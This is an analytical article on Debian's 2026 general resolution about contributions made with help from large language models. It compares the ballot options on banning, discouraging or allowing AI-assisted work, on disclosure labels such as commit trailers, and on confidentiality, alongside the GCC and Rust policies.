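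The argument for drawing the line there concerns who checks the AI's output. Spreemann wrote that generative AI raises practical, legal, ethical and ecological concerns that call for extra care, and that this work often falls on people other than the one using the AI. He feared that the imbalance would wear away the trust and respect between contributors. A developer who asks an LLM for an analysis has to sort out any mistakes in it before writing anything, but if the developer submits the model's patch, that work may fall to the reviewer.

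Nelson's account of Rust supports this. On 5 August the main Rust repository had 1,281 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for review or a decision). Most of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea, and writing the code faster does not speed up that decision. Some contributors paste a reviewer's comments into an LLM and paste its answer back. Nelson called this a waste of everyone's time and a breach of trust.

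Rust already had more people who wanted to write code than people willing to review it, so the backlog does not measure the effect of AI. In Debian, which works differently, Spreemann's argument applies to new packages, bug reports and patches from non-members, because somebody else has to read them. It is weaker for maintainers who use an LLM on their own packages and check the result themselves, although whoever takes over the package later will inherit the code.

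### What the GCC and Rust policies allow

As of August 2026, the two policies that inspired Option 7 both restricted LLM-written code, but neither banned all of it.

Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* reported in July that GCC's steering committee had adopted its rules. Under the *AI Policy*, GCC declines "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM-generated content. The news site It's FOSS puts the threshold at around 15 lines of code or text, the point at which copyright applies, and says that several smaller edits by the same person can add up to it. Maintainers may accept shorter LLM-generated contributions if contributors mark them clearly. They may also accept LLM-written test cases of any length. Contributors may still use LLMs for research, debugging and finding bugs, as long as the output stays out of the contribution. GCC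 will review these rules by the start of 2027.

Rust's rules cover only its main repository. Contributors may use LLMs to answer questions, analyse, check or review, but "not to create." The project is nevertheless running an experiment with LLM-written code. A reviewer has to agree in advance to look at the code, the author has to disclose it and test it thoroughly, and it must not change critical parts of the compiler. If LLMs wrote more than half of the changes merged in a six-week window, Rust would stop merging new ones for at least ten days.

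Nelson explained that Rust could neither ban LLMs outright nor simply allow them, because it makes decisions by consensus and had none on this question. Debian decides by voting, so a majority could have adopted a rule that many developers rejected. Option 7 was stricter than both of the policies it was modeled on. It kept the distinction between assistance and output but had no allowance for short edits, no exception for tests, no experiment and no review date.

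### One bug under both proposals

Benencia fixed a bug in foremost that made the program read the wrong memory when the settings file had a blank line. Suppose a maintainer asks an LLM to find the cause of this bug, checks that the answer is right, and then writes the missing test for an empty line by hand.

Option 7 allows this, because the LLM only analysed the code and none of its output enters the package. The maintainer would also have to write the bug report and the changelog entry personally. Option 1 is less clear. It could be read narrowly to allow the fix, since the maintainer wrote it without assistance. But Geiger also wrote that "LLM-assisted contributions should be prohibited", and finding the bug is surely assistance. The broader reading, which would ban the fix, seems closer to what he intended. GCC would accept the fix, and Rust would accept it if the maintainer disclosed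 how the bug was found.

Options 1 and 7 both forbid the maintainer from submitting the fix that the LLM wrote, even if it is correct and identical to what the maintainer would have typed. GCC could accept the fix with a label, since a check for an empty line takes far fewer than 15 lines. Rust could accept it with disclosure, either as a trivial change or under the rules of its experiment.

The difficult case lies between these two, when the maintainer reads the LLM's fix, closes the window and writes a new version. Verhelst understood Option 7 to allow this, and Mahinovs mocked the idea of typing all the code yourself while the AI stands over you like a taskmaster. Spreemann's text doesn't specify how much a person has to change before a model's output becomes human work. Rust's policy lets contributors study an LLM's solutions and then write their own from scratch, but if they edit the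 model's text, it still counts as LLM-created however much they change. GCC also rules out longer contributions derived from LLM output, which according to Linuxiac includes code that a human has rewritten.

Mahinovs also argued that, because Option 7 covers messages, someone who writes a bug report in their native language and translates it into English with a modern tool would be submitting the output of generative AI. A literal reading of the text supports him. GCC exempts translations that the contributor has verified, and Rust permits them with disclosure. Option 7 has no such exception, so this contributor would have to send the report untranslated or find a person to translate it.

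## Options 3, 6 and 8: three proposals to discourage AI use

Ian Jackson (Option 3), Tobias Frost (Option 6) and Holger Levsen (Option 8) all urged contributors to avoid AI, but their proposals would have allowed AI-written code into Debian. Jackson's proposal included compulsory rules and disciplinary action, while Frost's and Levsen's contained only advice. The table compares the three texts published on Debian's vote page.

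| | Option 3 (Jackson) | Option 6 (Frost) | Option 8 (Levsen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in code and packaging | Request to avoid it | Encouragement to avoid it where practical | Encouragement to avoid it where practical |
| AI in messages to people | Forbidden, unless moderators make an exception | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Disclosure | Compulsory for any LLM use | Voluntary, as a courtesy | Voluntary, "we appreciate" it |
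| Maintainers who refuse AI-assisted work | Everyone must respect their ban | They remain free to refuse | Not mentioned |
| Penalty | Disciplinary action for breaking a rule | None | None |

### Requests and rules in Option 3

In January, during a discussion about what information to include with uploads, Jackson described generative AI as an environmental disaster, an investment scam, a scheme for impoverishing workers and "a criminal conspiracy (of which Debian is a victim!)" (Jackson, 2026, *"AI" is fractally terrible and should be beyond our pale*). Lucas Nussbaum suggested that if Jackson wanted a ban, he should propose an official policy. Jackson said he could hardly believe that Debian needed one, and that even developers who didn't care about the environment, workers or democracy should surely care about Debian itself.

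Sean Whitton replied that he probably agreed about the harms, but asked Jackson to take a step back and not to direct his anger at Nussbaum. In the summer Jackson proposed a policy, and Whitton seconded it.

The proposal begins with another long list of harms, including damage to free software communities, exploitation of authors, fraud and hazards to users' mental health. Jackson concluded that ethical and safe use of LLMs is "almost impossible". He asked contributors to avoid LLMs in their Debian work, decision-makers within Debian to discourage LLM use as much as practical, and everyone outside Debian to stop using LLMs too. He expected that discouraging use within Debian would involve uncomfortable compromises, and accepted that not everyone outside it would heed his request.

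Nobody would have faced discipline for ignoring these requests. The penalties applied to a separate list of requirements:

- People must write their messages to other people without LLM help. This covers bug reports, mailing-list posts, discussions on Salsa and posts on Planet Debian, a site that collects contributors' blogs.
- They must disclose any use of LLMs for Debian work.
- They must respect a complete ban by an individual maintainer or project, including an upstream project.

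Option 3 was therefore stricter about prose than about code. A developer could have uploaded packaging files written by an LLM if they disclosed it and no ban applied to that package, but could not have asked the LLM to draft an email about the upload. Mahinovs summarised the option as rejecting AI-assisted contributions through the Code of Conduct, which overlooks this difference. In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, Verhelst more accurately called it weaker than Option 1 in some places and stronger in others. Option 3 covered a volunteer's personal blog post if it appeared on Planet Debian, whereas Option 1 covered only official communication from Debian.

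The disclosure rule would have made maintainers' bans workable, since maintainers can't refuse AI-assisted work without knowing which work it is. But Jackson set no minimum level of AI use for disclosure. Read literally, his text would have required developers to disclose that they had asked an LLM to explain a compiler error, even if they then fixed the problem without help.

The clause about upstream bans would have also let Debian discipline its developers for work they sent to other projects. For example, if a Debian developer knowingly violated GCC's policy by sending it a long LLM-written patch, Debian could have treated that as misconduct.

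### Enforcement through the Code of Conduct

The existing Code of Conduct reserves bans for serious or persistent offenders, but Jackson wanted any breach of his requirements to count as a violation and to result in "swift and proportionate disciplinary action". Under that wording, even a first offence would require some response, though a reminder might be enough.

Moderators and disciplinary teams would have interpreted the rules. They could also have made "narrow and tailored exceptions" to the rule on messages, but Jackson did not give them the power to make exceptions to disclosure or maintainers' bans.

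Some of these rules fit naturally in the Code of Conduct, which deals with how people treat one another. Someone who answers a colleague's question with unread LLM output wastes that colleague's time. It is harder to see how a developer who privately consults an LLM and forgets to mention it has mistreated anyone. Verhelst thought the proposed text was not particularly well phrased. Mahinovs called the whole option a "dictatorial nightmare" and suspected that Jackson wanted compulsory disclosure so that Debian could ban people more efficiently.

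Mahinovs also complained that Jackson gave no sources for his list of harms. He pointed out that using an LLM does not always involve fraud, and that people can download many models and run them without depending on the companies Jackson called horrible. These are fair criticisms of a text that would have justified disciplinary action. But some of Jackson's objections also apply to downloadable models. A company may have trained such a model on authors' work without permission, and people can use it to flood a mailing list as easily as with a commercial service.

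### Why Jackson called a complete ban impractical

Jackson wrote that, ideally, no software that people rely on would contain LLM output. He considered a complete ban impractical for now because parts of the wider software world, including many upstream projects, disagree. Debian could not do without their programs, as Ansgar had pointed out in February.

This explains why Jackson did not try to remove AI-written code from the whole archive, but not why he only asked Debian's own contributors to avoid LLMs instead of requiring it. Options 1 and 7 banned AI output in direct contributions while exempting upstream software. Jackson seconded Option 1, so he at least wanted voters to have that stricter choice.

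Unlike both bans, his compromise let contributors disclose that they had used an LLM and still submit the code, unless the maintainer refused such work. Option 3 therefore gave people less reason to lie about code than Option 1 did. They still had a reason to hide an LLM's help with messages, because disclosing it would have meant admitting a violation.

### People who write in a second language

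Mahinovs noted that his objection to Option 7, that it would bar LLM translation, also applied to Option 3. A bug report translated from Portuguese by an LLM would have broken the rule on messages, even if the contributor had found the bug themselves and checked the English as well as they could.

When Debian's developers discussed the problem in May 2024, Stefano Zacchiroli suggested letting people use AI tools to improve their own text but not to create it from scratch. He thought this would matter most to non-native speakers, who have more to gain from help with proofreading and editing. He also expected LLMs and ordinary grammar checkers to become harder to tell apart.

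Russ Allbery agreed that translation and grammar tools were useful, but he asked non-native speakers not to feel that they had to replace their own prose with an LLM's. He compared the style of ChatGPT and similar tools to "a McKinsey consultant trying to sell war crimes to a marketing executive". He said he would much rather puzzle out odd English and work through an occasional misunderstanding to hear from a real person.

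Allbery's answer is a good reason for readers to be patient with imperfect English, but a weaker reason to punish people who don't want to send it. He was making a personal plea that left the choice to the writer. Someone who needs an hour to write three paragraphs in English may reasonably prefer to spend that hour on the bug, since the writing takes just as long when readers are patient.

Jackson's provision for exceptions partly answers the objection. Moderators could have allowed individual contributors to use a translation tool, or perhaps interpreted the rule to permit translation in general. But "narrow and tailored" suggests individual permission, and a newcomer reporting a first bug is unlikely to know whom to ask. The false accusations that Rust's policy warns about would also be more serious when they could lead to discipline.

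Jackson could have avoided most of this by exempting translation and proofreading, roughly as Zacchiroli had. The rule would still have stopped people from pasting a reviewer's question into an LLM and sending back the answer. But moderators would have found the rule harder to apply, because they can't easily tell whether someone used an LLM to translate their thoughts or to supply them.

### Option 6 and the right to refuse AI-assisted work

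Frost's proposal recognised concerns about copyright, privacy, quality and the health of free software communities. It encouraged contributors to avoid generative AI where practical and to prefer "human authorship, collaboration, and technical understanding". It also asked those who use external AI services to take particular care with confidential information, such as unpublished security reports and cryptographic keys.

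Frost did not want Debian to prescribe how people work. He wrote that the project had long relied on its contributors' judgement and that they remained responsible for everything they submitted, whatever tools they used.

That freedom also extended to people who reject AI, since nothing in the resolution would have obliged contributors to use it or stopped maintainers from turning down AI-assisted work. According to *Debian General Resolution*, only Options 3 and 6 stated explicitly that maintainers may refuse. The constitution already let developers make decisions about their own work, so Frost was mostly confirming a freedom they had. The sentence would still have been useful in an argument, because without it a contributor whose patch had been turned down could say that Debian judged every patch on its quality alone.

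Options 3 and 6 protected this freedom in different ways. If a developer uploaded an LLM-written fix to a package whose maintainer doesn't accept such work, Option 3 would have let the maintainer report it as a violation of the Code of Conduct. Option 6 would have required the two developers to settle the matter through Debian's "existing collaborative processes", which means talking to each other first and perhaps involving others later. Levsen's Option 8 did not address the situation.

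Hertzog wanted every maintainer and team to be free to forbid LLM-assisted contributions in the parts of Debian they look after, even if the project as a whole allowed them. He hoped this would persuade opponents of LLMs to stay. The drawback is that people who contribute to many packages would have to find out which maintainers accept AI-assisted work.

### Disclosure as a courtesy

Frost encouraged people to disclose AI use so that others could avoid AI-assisted material if they wished. He described this as a courtesy to fellow contributors. Disclosure was not meant to impose different technical or procedural standards on AI-assisted work.

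This fits poorly with the right to refuse. If a maintainer rejects everything made with AI, a patch labelled as AI-assisted is treated differently from an identical unlabelled patch. Mahinovs thought contributors would stop disclosing their AI use to avoid having a useful change, such as a security fix, rejected for no good reason. A maintainer who wanted to refuse AI-assisted work would then have to rely on contributors to disclose it even though they had a reason not to.

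Frost's approach works better for contributors who know each other than for a stranger who wants a single bug fixed. Someone who expects to work with a maintainer for years has more to lose from being caught hiding AI use than from having one patch rejected. Option 3 would have made hiding AI use a violation without making it easier to detect.

### Whether advice without penalties would have had any effect

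A request to avoid AI "where practical" is easy to comply with because each contributor decides what is practical. Benencia, who had used an LLM for most of his recent contributions, could have continued as before. Mahinovs found Option 6 acceptable but "so watered down" that he expected it to cause further arguments over the details.

He was right that the text left much unsettled, including how much effort a contributor should make to avoid AI and what should happen when a maintainer's refusal holds up an important fix. But official advice can change behaviour without penalties. A newcomer who hasn't formed habits might follow it, and a packaging team that wanted a stricter rule could cite it. Nobody knows how many people would have changed what they did.

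Option 6 may have mattered more for the reassurance it would have offered each side. It would have officially recognised the concerns of AI's opponents, and AI users would have known that their colleagues could not treat them as rule-breakers. Verhelst placed the proposal near Option 5 but leaning towards the sceptics, and Frost himself seconded Option 5. In the vote, 276 people ranked Option 6 above "None of the above", only five fewer than for the winner.

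### Levsen's climate argument

Levsen had been making the argument behind Option 8 for more than a year. In May 2025, Mahinovs objected that critics of LLMs were giving too little weight to the freedom of the people who use them. Levsen answered that this freedom has to be weighed against the harm it does to everyone, and compared using an LLM to flying a private jet. He also claimed at the time that LLMs did not work.

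Option 8 no longer relied on that claim. Levsen wrote that he had no concern with the technology itself, which is "just maths" and enough training material. He objected to how companies train and promote it, their economic and political motives, and the effect on limited resources. His argument could therefore hold however capable the models become, though a model trained and run with much less environmental damage would weaken it. Verhelst, who believed the problems with LLMs need not last, found Option 8 closest to his own position.

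The central claim is that global LLM usage accelerates the destruction of the planet's ecosystem. Levsen wrote that he did not understand how anyone could agree with this and not regard it as a deal-breaker. He connected it to Debian by saying that all of Debian's users live on this planet, so protecting it is a matter of life and death for them. This resembles the Social Contract's promise to put users' interests first, although he did not cite it.

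Levsen then addressed a reply he said he had heard too often, that other activities also harm the climate, some of them more. Ansgar had made a similar argument to him in June 2025, when developers were discussing whether to accept an offer from AI companies. Levsen wanted to refuse on moral grounds, saying the companies had stolen from everyone and were helping to burn down "our only planet faster". Ansgar replied that in-person conferences, cryptocurrencies and "rebuilding software just to observe that no changes happen" did the same. The last example resembles the work of Reproducible Builds, a project that makes it possible to rebuild a program and check that the result is identical. Levsen's email signature includes an address at the project.

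Levsen answered in Option 8 that one harmful activity does not excuse another. He argued that if other people won't stop, there is all the more reason to make up for their irresponsibility.

This answers the crudest version of the reply. But Ansgar had also written that some of the other activities might have less value than LLMs, and Levsen did not address this. Debian's developers fly to conferences because they think meeting in person is worth the emissions. If they may weigh benefits against emissions for travel, they need a reason not to do so for LLMs. Calling the climate a deal-breaker leaves out this weighing, which Levsen had accepted in 2025 when he wrote about the cost of freedom.

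The private jet comparison would give a reason if LLM use in Debian were similarly wasteful, but Levsen gave no figures for the energy used or the time saved. Even Geiger, no defender of the technology, had conceded that individual LLM sessions do not use massive resources. Levsen could answer that companies build data centres to meet total demand, to which every user adds a little. That is true, but it means one developer's share of the harm is small, so benefits could outweigh it more easily than they could a deal-breaker.

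### Why Option 8 was only a position statement

Levsen called LLM use a deal-breaker, but Levsen's Option 8 asks no more of contributors than Frost's Option 6. Both include the same sentence encouraging contributors to avoid LLMs where practical. Option 8 uses stronger language, but it omits Frost's advice on confidential information and the sentence protecting maintainers who refuse AI-assisted work.

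Levsen explained that his text was "just a position statement" because LLM use can be hard or impossible to detect and Debian cannot impose its policies on the projects it packages. Both facts limit what a ban could achieve, but Debian could still ban LLM use in direct contributions and rely on people's honesty, as Option 1 did.

His wish to avoid a fight between developers probably explains the mild request better. Option 8 condemned the use of LLMs and the resources they consume, but explicitly not the people who use them: "Fight the game, but not the players." Matthew Vernon, one of its seconders, made a similar distinction in February when he wrote that AI companies were trying to make everyone complicit in their unethical behaviour.

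The distinction between LLM use and LLM users is difficult to maintain, because using an LLM is a choice people make. A developer who read that Levsen could not understand how anyone would disagree with him might well have felt criticised. Still, condemning an activity is very different in practice from disciplining the people who do it. Under Option 8, a developer who used an LLM every day could have stayed in good standing and asked a colleague for help without fear of a complaint.

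### Whether Debian should make a statement about the climate

Hertzog shared much of Levsen's concern. He would have made LLMs disappear if he could, and as a politician he would have forbidden new data centres unless their builders also supplied enough renewable energy to run them. But he believed that Debian's statements have a negligible effect on policy-makers. He also thought that Debian had grown by focusing on technical excellence and staying relatively far from politics, except in how it treats people. He cared about climate change but did not see how raising it in a Debian statement would help. He nevertheless found Option 8 acceptable.

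A similar disagreement arose in April 2022, after Julian Andres Klode called on Debian to define a path to climate neutrality. His suggestions included combining bug fixes into fewer, larger uploads. One developer shared his worry but suspected that Debian's members could do more by working the extra minutes at their paid jobs and donating one percent of the additional income to the right cause. In 2026 Klode seconded Option 2, which allows AI-assisted work.

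Hertzog was probably right about policy-makers, but Levsen addressed his request to Debian's contributors. They can decide how much they use LLMs, and other free software projects might notice if a well-known distribution asked its members to use them less. Debian is also responsible for the resources its work consumes, whether or not any government listens to it. It can make the request without claiming expertise in climate policy.

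It raises the question of why the statement should single out LLMs. Mahinovs pointed out that Debian doesn't require people to do their other work with sustainable electricity. He thought the project should have a sustainability policy for data centres regardless of the AI debate. Such a policy could also cover Debian's build machines and the repeated rebuilding that Ansgar complained about.

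## Options 2 and 4: two proposals to allow AI use and ask for disclosure

Lucas Nussbaum (Option 2) and Pierre-Elliott Bécue (Option 4) both wanted Debian to accept AI-assisted work if contributors took responsibility for it and disclosed their use of AI. Neither was enthusiastic about the technology. In his text on Debian's vote page, Nussbaum listed concerns about the quality, maintainability and legal status of AI-assisted work, the behaviour of scrapers, and AI's effects on society, the IT industry, free software and the environment. He justified allowing it in one sentence, on the grounds that many contributors find AI tools helpful for their Debian work, and ultimately for improving Debian.

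Mahinovs considered Option 2 an acceptable starting point but complained that Nussbaum named these concerns without really addressing them. The complaint is accurate for the environment and the scrapers. Two of the six conditions limit which tools people may use, but they concern a tool's terms of service and the handling of confidential data, not its energy use or how its maker collected the training data. Mahinovs wanted the text to encourage local tools and environmentally responsible services. Hertzog hoped for a later statement discouraging LLMs from companies that behave unethically, although he wasn't sure there were any good ones.

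### The six conditions of Option 2

Contributors should first check that the AI tool's terms of service don't restrict what Debian can do with the output. If a provider prohibited commercial use, for example, Debian could not distribute the output as free software. Contributors would need to check each tool only once, unless its terms changed.

The licensing condition is harder to meet. Contributors should verify their right to submit any existing code in the output that belongs to somebody else. But they first have to recognise such code, and a model may reproduce a passage with no indication of its source. Hertzog would legally require AI companies to document their training material, but even a complete list would not show the source of a particular answer. Nussbaum removed the sentence about attribution that was in his February draft but kept the heading "Licensing and Attribution". The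 removal matters less than it seems, because many free licences require attribution anyway.

Under the accountability condition, contributors vouch for the merit, security, licence compliance and usefulness of what they submit. They should understand it fully and be prepared to justify it. A contributor who has to paste a reviewer's questions into an LLM to answer them, as Nelson described at the Rust project, would not meet this condition. Verhelst summed up the caveats in Option 2 as "make sure you know what you're doing" in *Programming and GR 2026 002*.

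The fourth condition is disclosure. The fifth builds on an existing custom of discussing plans with the project before reporting the same problem in many packages. Nussbaum wanted people to do the same before submitting "bulk or autonomously generated contributions", and wanted a human to oversee any automated process. Mahinovs read this as a reminder not to neglect the custom now that large changes are easier to make, but the condition also covers a single patch that an AI agent produces on its own.

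Finally, contributors must not give confidential information to tools that send data to "untrusted providers". Nussbaum added those words in February after someone pointed out privately that his draft needlessly ruled out local models and any AI server Debian might one day provide. He did not define "untrusted", so a developer with an unpublished security report would have had to decide whether a company's promise not to store it was good enough.

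### Personal responsibility in Option 4

Bécue wrote that Debian does not endorse or recommend AI assistants for software development, because they raise concerns about ethics, legality and copyright. But he argued that people were already using them and that they were "here to stay". He thought a ban would be unenforceable and do more harm than good, so he preferred to make contributors responsible for their work.

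Mahinovs found it weird to decline to recommend AI and then immediately accept it from Debian's own contributors. But the two positions are compatible. In its Social Contract, Debian already accommodates users who need non-free programs while promising to remain free itself.

Bécue was right that people were already using the tools. In February, a participant in the mailing-list debate wrote that people were using LLMs "in large amounts" and admitted finding them useful, but also called them mass plagiarism tools in many ways. Whether the tools are here to stay matters less to the argument, because a supporter of a ban could expect the rest of the world to use AI indefinitely and still want Debian to keep it out of its own work.

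Under Bécue's guidelines, AI-assisted work must comply with the DFSG, and the person submitting it must understand it and be able to defend it. They must also add any sign-off and cryptographic signature themselves. A sign-off is a line in which a named person vouches for a change, usually including their right to submit it. The signature proves that the sender of an upload had a particular developer's key. If an AI agent could use that key, a valid signature would no longer show that the developer had approved the upload. Bécue therefore also required that a person explicitly submit anything that goes into production, such as a package upload or a change to a project's main branch.

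Options 2 and 4 differ on automated uploads. If a developer set up an agent to update outdated packages every night and upload those that passed their tests, Nussbaum's conditions could allow it, provided the developer discussed it beforehand and oversaw the agent. Bécue's would not, because no person would explicitly submit each upload. Verhelst called Option 4 a weaker, more compact form of Option 2 and didn't understand why the two proposers had not merged them. Mahinovs also thought the two options were much the same.

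Bécue was also stricter about confidentiality. He ruled out all cloud-based AI for sensitive or non-public data, including discussions on debian-private, the developers' private mailing list. Nussbaum would have let developers use a remote service they had reason to trust.

### Whether "should" means "must"

Nussbaum wrote that contributors "should disclose the use of the tool", and Bécue wrote that AI-assisted work "should be marked as such". Nussbaum's AI-assisted comparison of the ballot options, *Debian General Resolution*, lists disclosure as "Required" for both proposals. It uses the same label for Option 3, where Jackson used the stronger wording that any LLM use "must be disclosed".

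Both proposers used stronger words elsewhere than they did for disclosure. Nussbaum's six conditions contain one "must", in the condition on confidentiality. Bécue wrote that work "must" comply with the DFSG and that no cloud-based AI "shall" process sensitive data. If they had wanted disclosure to be equally strict, they could have used the same words. The instructions for producing the comparison, *SPEC — Reproduce the Debian GR (LLM usage) ballot comparison* (2026), offered the label "expected" as well as "required" and "encouraged". "Expected" would have suited both proposals better.

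Nussbaum probably meant that people ought to disclose their AI use unless they have a good reason not to. Reading every "should" in Option 2 as a "must" would leave no reason for him to have used both words. There is still some support for "Required". Nussbaum allowed AI-assisted contributions "provided the following conditions are met", and disclosure is one of the conditions, so on a strict reading Debian would not have allowed a largely AI-written patch without a label. Bécue also called the marking a "rule" and told people to add it when in doubt.

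The practical difference would have been small, because neither proposal included a penalty. A reviewer could have cited the resolution when asking for a label, and a contributor who repeatedly refused would have lost some trust. Debian's constitution forbids developers to work actively against the project's decisions. Forgetting a label hardly counts as that, but advising newcomers to hide their AI use might. Under Option 3, by contrast, a missing label could have led to disciplinary action.

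### How much AI use to disclose

Nussbaum asked for disclosure when a tool generated or substantially assisted "a significant portion of a contribution". He did not specify how much is significant, but the word "portion" makes it depend on the size of the contribution. If an LLM writes a one-line fix, it has written the entire contribution, but thirty lines might be an insignificant part of a two-thousand-line patch.

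DebOps, a separate project that automates the management of Debian-based servers, requires contributors to label a commit (a recorded set of changes) if an LLM originally created more than ten of the added lines. A single line is enough if it affects the program's logic, such as a condition or a configuration value. The missing blank-line check in foremost, the file-recovery program that Benencia repaired, would therefore need a label if an LLM wrote it. Under Option 2, the check would need a label if it were a separate patch, but perhaps not if it were part of a large update.

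The number of lines changed doesn't always show whether a contribution needs disclosure. During the February debate, Whitton gave the example of using an LLM as "a fancy find-and-replace" to reorganise code, which he did not regard as really generating code. Such a change might affect hundreds of lines without adding any new ideas. Conversely, an LLM might find a difficult bug that the developer then fixes by hand in two lines. "Substantially assisted" seems to cover that case, since the model supplied most of the insight even though it wrote none of the fix.

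Bécue asked for a label on any work assisted by generative AI, with no minimum amount of assistance. He acknowledged that people may not realise they are using it, for example when they use tab-completion in Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests how to continue what a programmer is typing. He trusted contributors to judge when the rule applied. The comparison overstates this by describing it as an exemption for lightweight tools. A contributor who knew that Copilot had written half a function would still have had reason to label the work.

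Option 4 could therefore have produced more labels than Option 2, even though Verhelst considered it the weaker proposal. Benencia's unmarked contributions are an example. Under Option 4, he should have marked all the Debian work an LLM had helped with, but not his fix to the upstream debugger pudb, because Bécue excluded upstream work. Under Option 2, he could have left contributions unmarked if the help was minor.

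### How a commit trailer works

Many developers record their changes with Git, a program that keeps the history of a set of files. Each commit has a message explaining the change. A trailer is a line at the end of this message that consists of a label, a colon and a value. A developer who fixed the bug in foremost with an LLM's help might write:

```
Skip blank lines in the settings file

Check that a line contains text before reading
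its last character.

Assisted-By: ExampleModel 2
```

The developer types the trailer or has a tool add it. It doesn't affect the program, but anyone reading the commit history can see it, and a search for "Assisted-By" finds all the commits labelled that way. Nussbaum suggested "Assisted-By" or "Generated-By" as a convenient option for commits, but contributors could choose any form of disclosure that the intended audience could clearly see. In a mailing-list post, a sentence at the top would be enough.

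Bécue suggested putting the label in the commit message or the changelog. The choice affects who sees it. A package includes its changelog but not normally its Git history, so someone who downloads only the source package would miss a label in the commit message.

A trailer also applies to the whole commit, so it can't show which lines came from the model. DebOps lets contributors explain in the commit message what the tool did, such as drafting new tests. In February, another participant in the debate wanted the LLM's unedited output in its own commit, which would show "how big the human part in the final product is". That would work well when a developer asks for code once and then corrects it, but would be less useful after a long session in which the developer and the model kept revising each other's work.

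### The arguments for disclosure

Mahinovs thought disclosure would help reviewers know which kinds of problems to look for. A tired human might mistype an option's name, while a model might invent a plausible one. Reviewers would also know not to treat polished work as evidence that its author understands it. Help Net Security listed people who, without disclosure, could judge only from the changes themselves, including developers who upload packages for others and security team members reading a patch for a stable release.

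Reviewers might trust unlabelled work too much. A missing label could mean that nobody used AI, that the contributor thought its part was insignificant, or that they had kept quiet about it. A label is a useful reason to look more closely, but reviewers would still need to check unlabelled work with their usual care.

Disclosure would also leave a record in case the law changes, which partly answers Jonathan Dowland's worry in February about building on legally tainted material. If a court decided that a particular model's output infringed copyright, Debian could search for the label and replace the affected code. This would require the label to name the model, which neither Nussbaum nor Bécue asked for. Debian also couldn't assume that unlabelled contributions were safe, but even an incomplete record would give developers somewhere to start.

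In his February draft, Nussbaum asked contributors to label AI-generated material in mailing lists and bug discussions, out of respect for people who want to avoid it. The ballot text kept the request but not the explanation. Readers could have used the labels to decide which messages to skip, and maintainers to decide which patches to refuse, but Nussbaum and Bécue did not address whether a maintainer may refuse a patch because it was AI-generated.

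### The arguments against disclosure

Debian can't check whether people disclose their AI use, so a request for labels is as hard to enforce as the ban that Bécue rejected. More people would probably comply with it, because writing a one-line label is much easier than giving up a tool they find useful. But the careless contributors whose work most needs checking might be the least likely to comply.

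Labels could also expose people to hostility. In a reply to Lieberman-Berg in February, Nussbaum wrote that developers who used AI kept quiet because some people attacked "people that admit using it". This is a problem for his own proposal, which asked them to admit it in public. Official permission might have made disclosure easier, because critics could no longer have accused them of breaking a rule. But a searchable label would also have shown critics which developers used AI. The Code of Conduct already requires people to treat one another with respect, and neither proposer added protection for those who disclosed.

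Someone posting as Martinx argued in the same debate that Debian should judge contributions by their quality and correctness, and that contributors should be responsible for filtering out bad output before they commit it. On this view, good work doesn't need a label, and having one doesn't excuse mistakes. This is persuasive for a short patch that a reviewer can check completely, but less so for a large package, where the reviewer has to rely partly on the author's understanding and would want to know how the author arrived at the code.

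The vague threshold makes all of this harder, because two honest developers could use an LLM in the same way and disagree about whether its help was substantial. A reviewer would then learn more from their labels about how cautious they are than about how they used AI. Bécue's advice to add a label when in doubt would mean fewer missing labels, but a package that a model wrote from scratch would get the same label as one where it suggested a better variable name. If most contributors came to use LLMs as often as Benencia, nearly every commit would have a label, and reviewers would soon stop noticing it.

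## Option 5: the winning text

Marc Haber's Option 5 encourages but does not require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Otherwise it mostly applies Debian's existing rules to AI-assisted work. Hertzog called it basically the status quo. Mahinovs, who liked it much better, summed up its practical effect as "no action as such". They were nearly right, but the option does add the request for disclosure and an explicit rule about sending confidential material to AI services.

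### Where the text came from

Haber had outlined his position in February. Replying to Martinx, he agreed that Debian should judge contributions by their quality, hold contributors responsible for them and avoid blanket restrictions on tools. He added that copyright and licensing remained a problem. In another message, Haber (2026) wrote that the few models useful for programming, or at least those available free of charge, probably ignored the licences of their training data. He expected a model trained only on DFSG-compliant material to be "vastly less useful than Claude".

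The text Haber proposed in July follows the same lines, including the unsolved copyright problem. He had wanted to see an LLM's unedited output in a separate commit, but Option 5 doesn't ask for that.

After the vote, Joey Hess, posting as see shy jo (2026), wrote that an LLM had largely generated the winning text, and linked to a July message on the voting list. Option 5 itself allows people to use LLMs this way if they review the output. An AI tool may have edited the opening paragraph even earlier, because the paragraph came from a February draft that Nussbaum had used such tools to improve. The misspellings in the sentence on disclosure suggest that somebody typed at least that sentence by hand.

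### A position statement that can change without a vote

Option 5 is a position statement under section 4.1(5) of the constitution. According to its opening paragraph on Debian's vote page, it describes the project's position when developers adopted it, and that position "may evolve as time passes" without another general resolution. Developers can still hold a vote if the project needs a decision and can't reach consensus.

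The wording stays the same until another resolution replaces it, but Debian's views and practices can diverge from it. Suppose that by 2028 nearly all developers want a label on every AI-assisted commit. They could add that to the project's packaging documentation without a vote, even though the 2026 statement makes disclosure voluntary. If some developers denied that there was a consensus, they could propose a resolution and look for five developers to second it. Option 5 doesn't specify who decides whether a consensus exists. A project as divided as Debian was in 2026 will probably follow the existing wording until somebody calls another vote.

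It would be hard for a developer to breach the constitution by working against this statement. Option 5 has no penalties and never uses the word "must". It says contributors "should" do some things and "are expected to" do others. Its clearest effect is that nobody can now claim that Debian as a whole prohibits or recommends LLM use.

### Neutrality and the claim about productivity

Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI in the software, packaging, documentation and other media it publishes. Contributors can submit AI-assisted work unless something forbids it, so in practice this position accepts LLMs. In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, Verhelst took it as a refusal to decide whether the project should accept them, which accurately describes what Debian declared but not the practical effect. The comparison of the ballot options, *Debian General Resolution*, calls Option 5 "neutral"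 but puts it at the permissive end of its scale, beyond Options 2 and 4, which both set conditions.

The next sentence is less neutral. It states that AI tools can "substantially improve the productivity of contributors when used responsibly", leaving volunteers more time for work that requires expertise, judgement, review and collaboration. Debian's founding documents contain no such claim, and Haber cited no evidence for it. Verhelst had concluded from his own experiments that LLMs could make a programmer more productive in some niches, which supports a weaker version of the claim.

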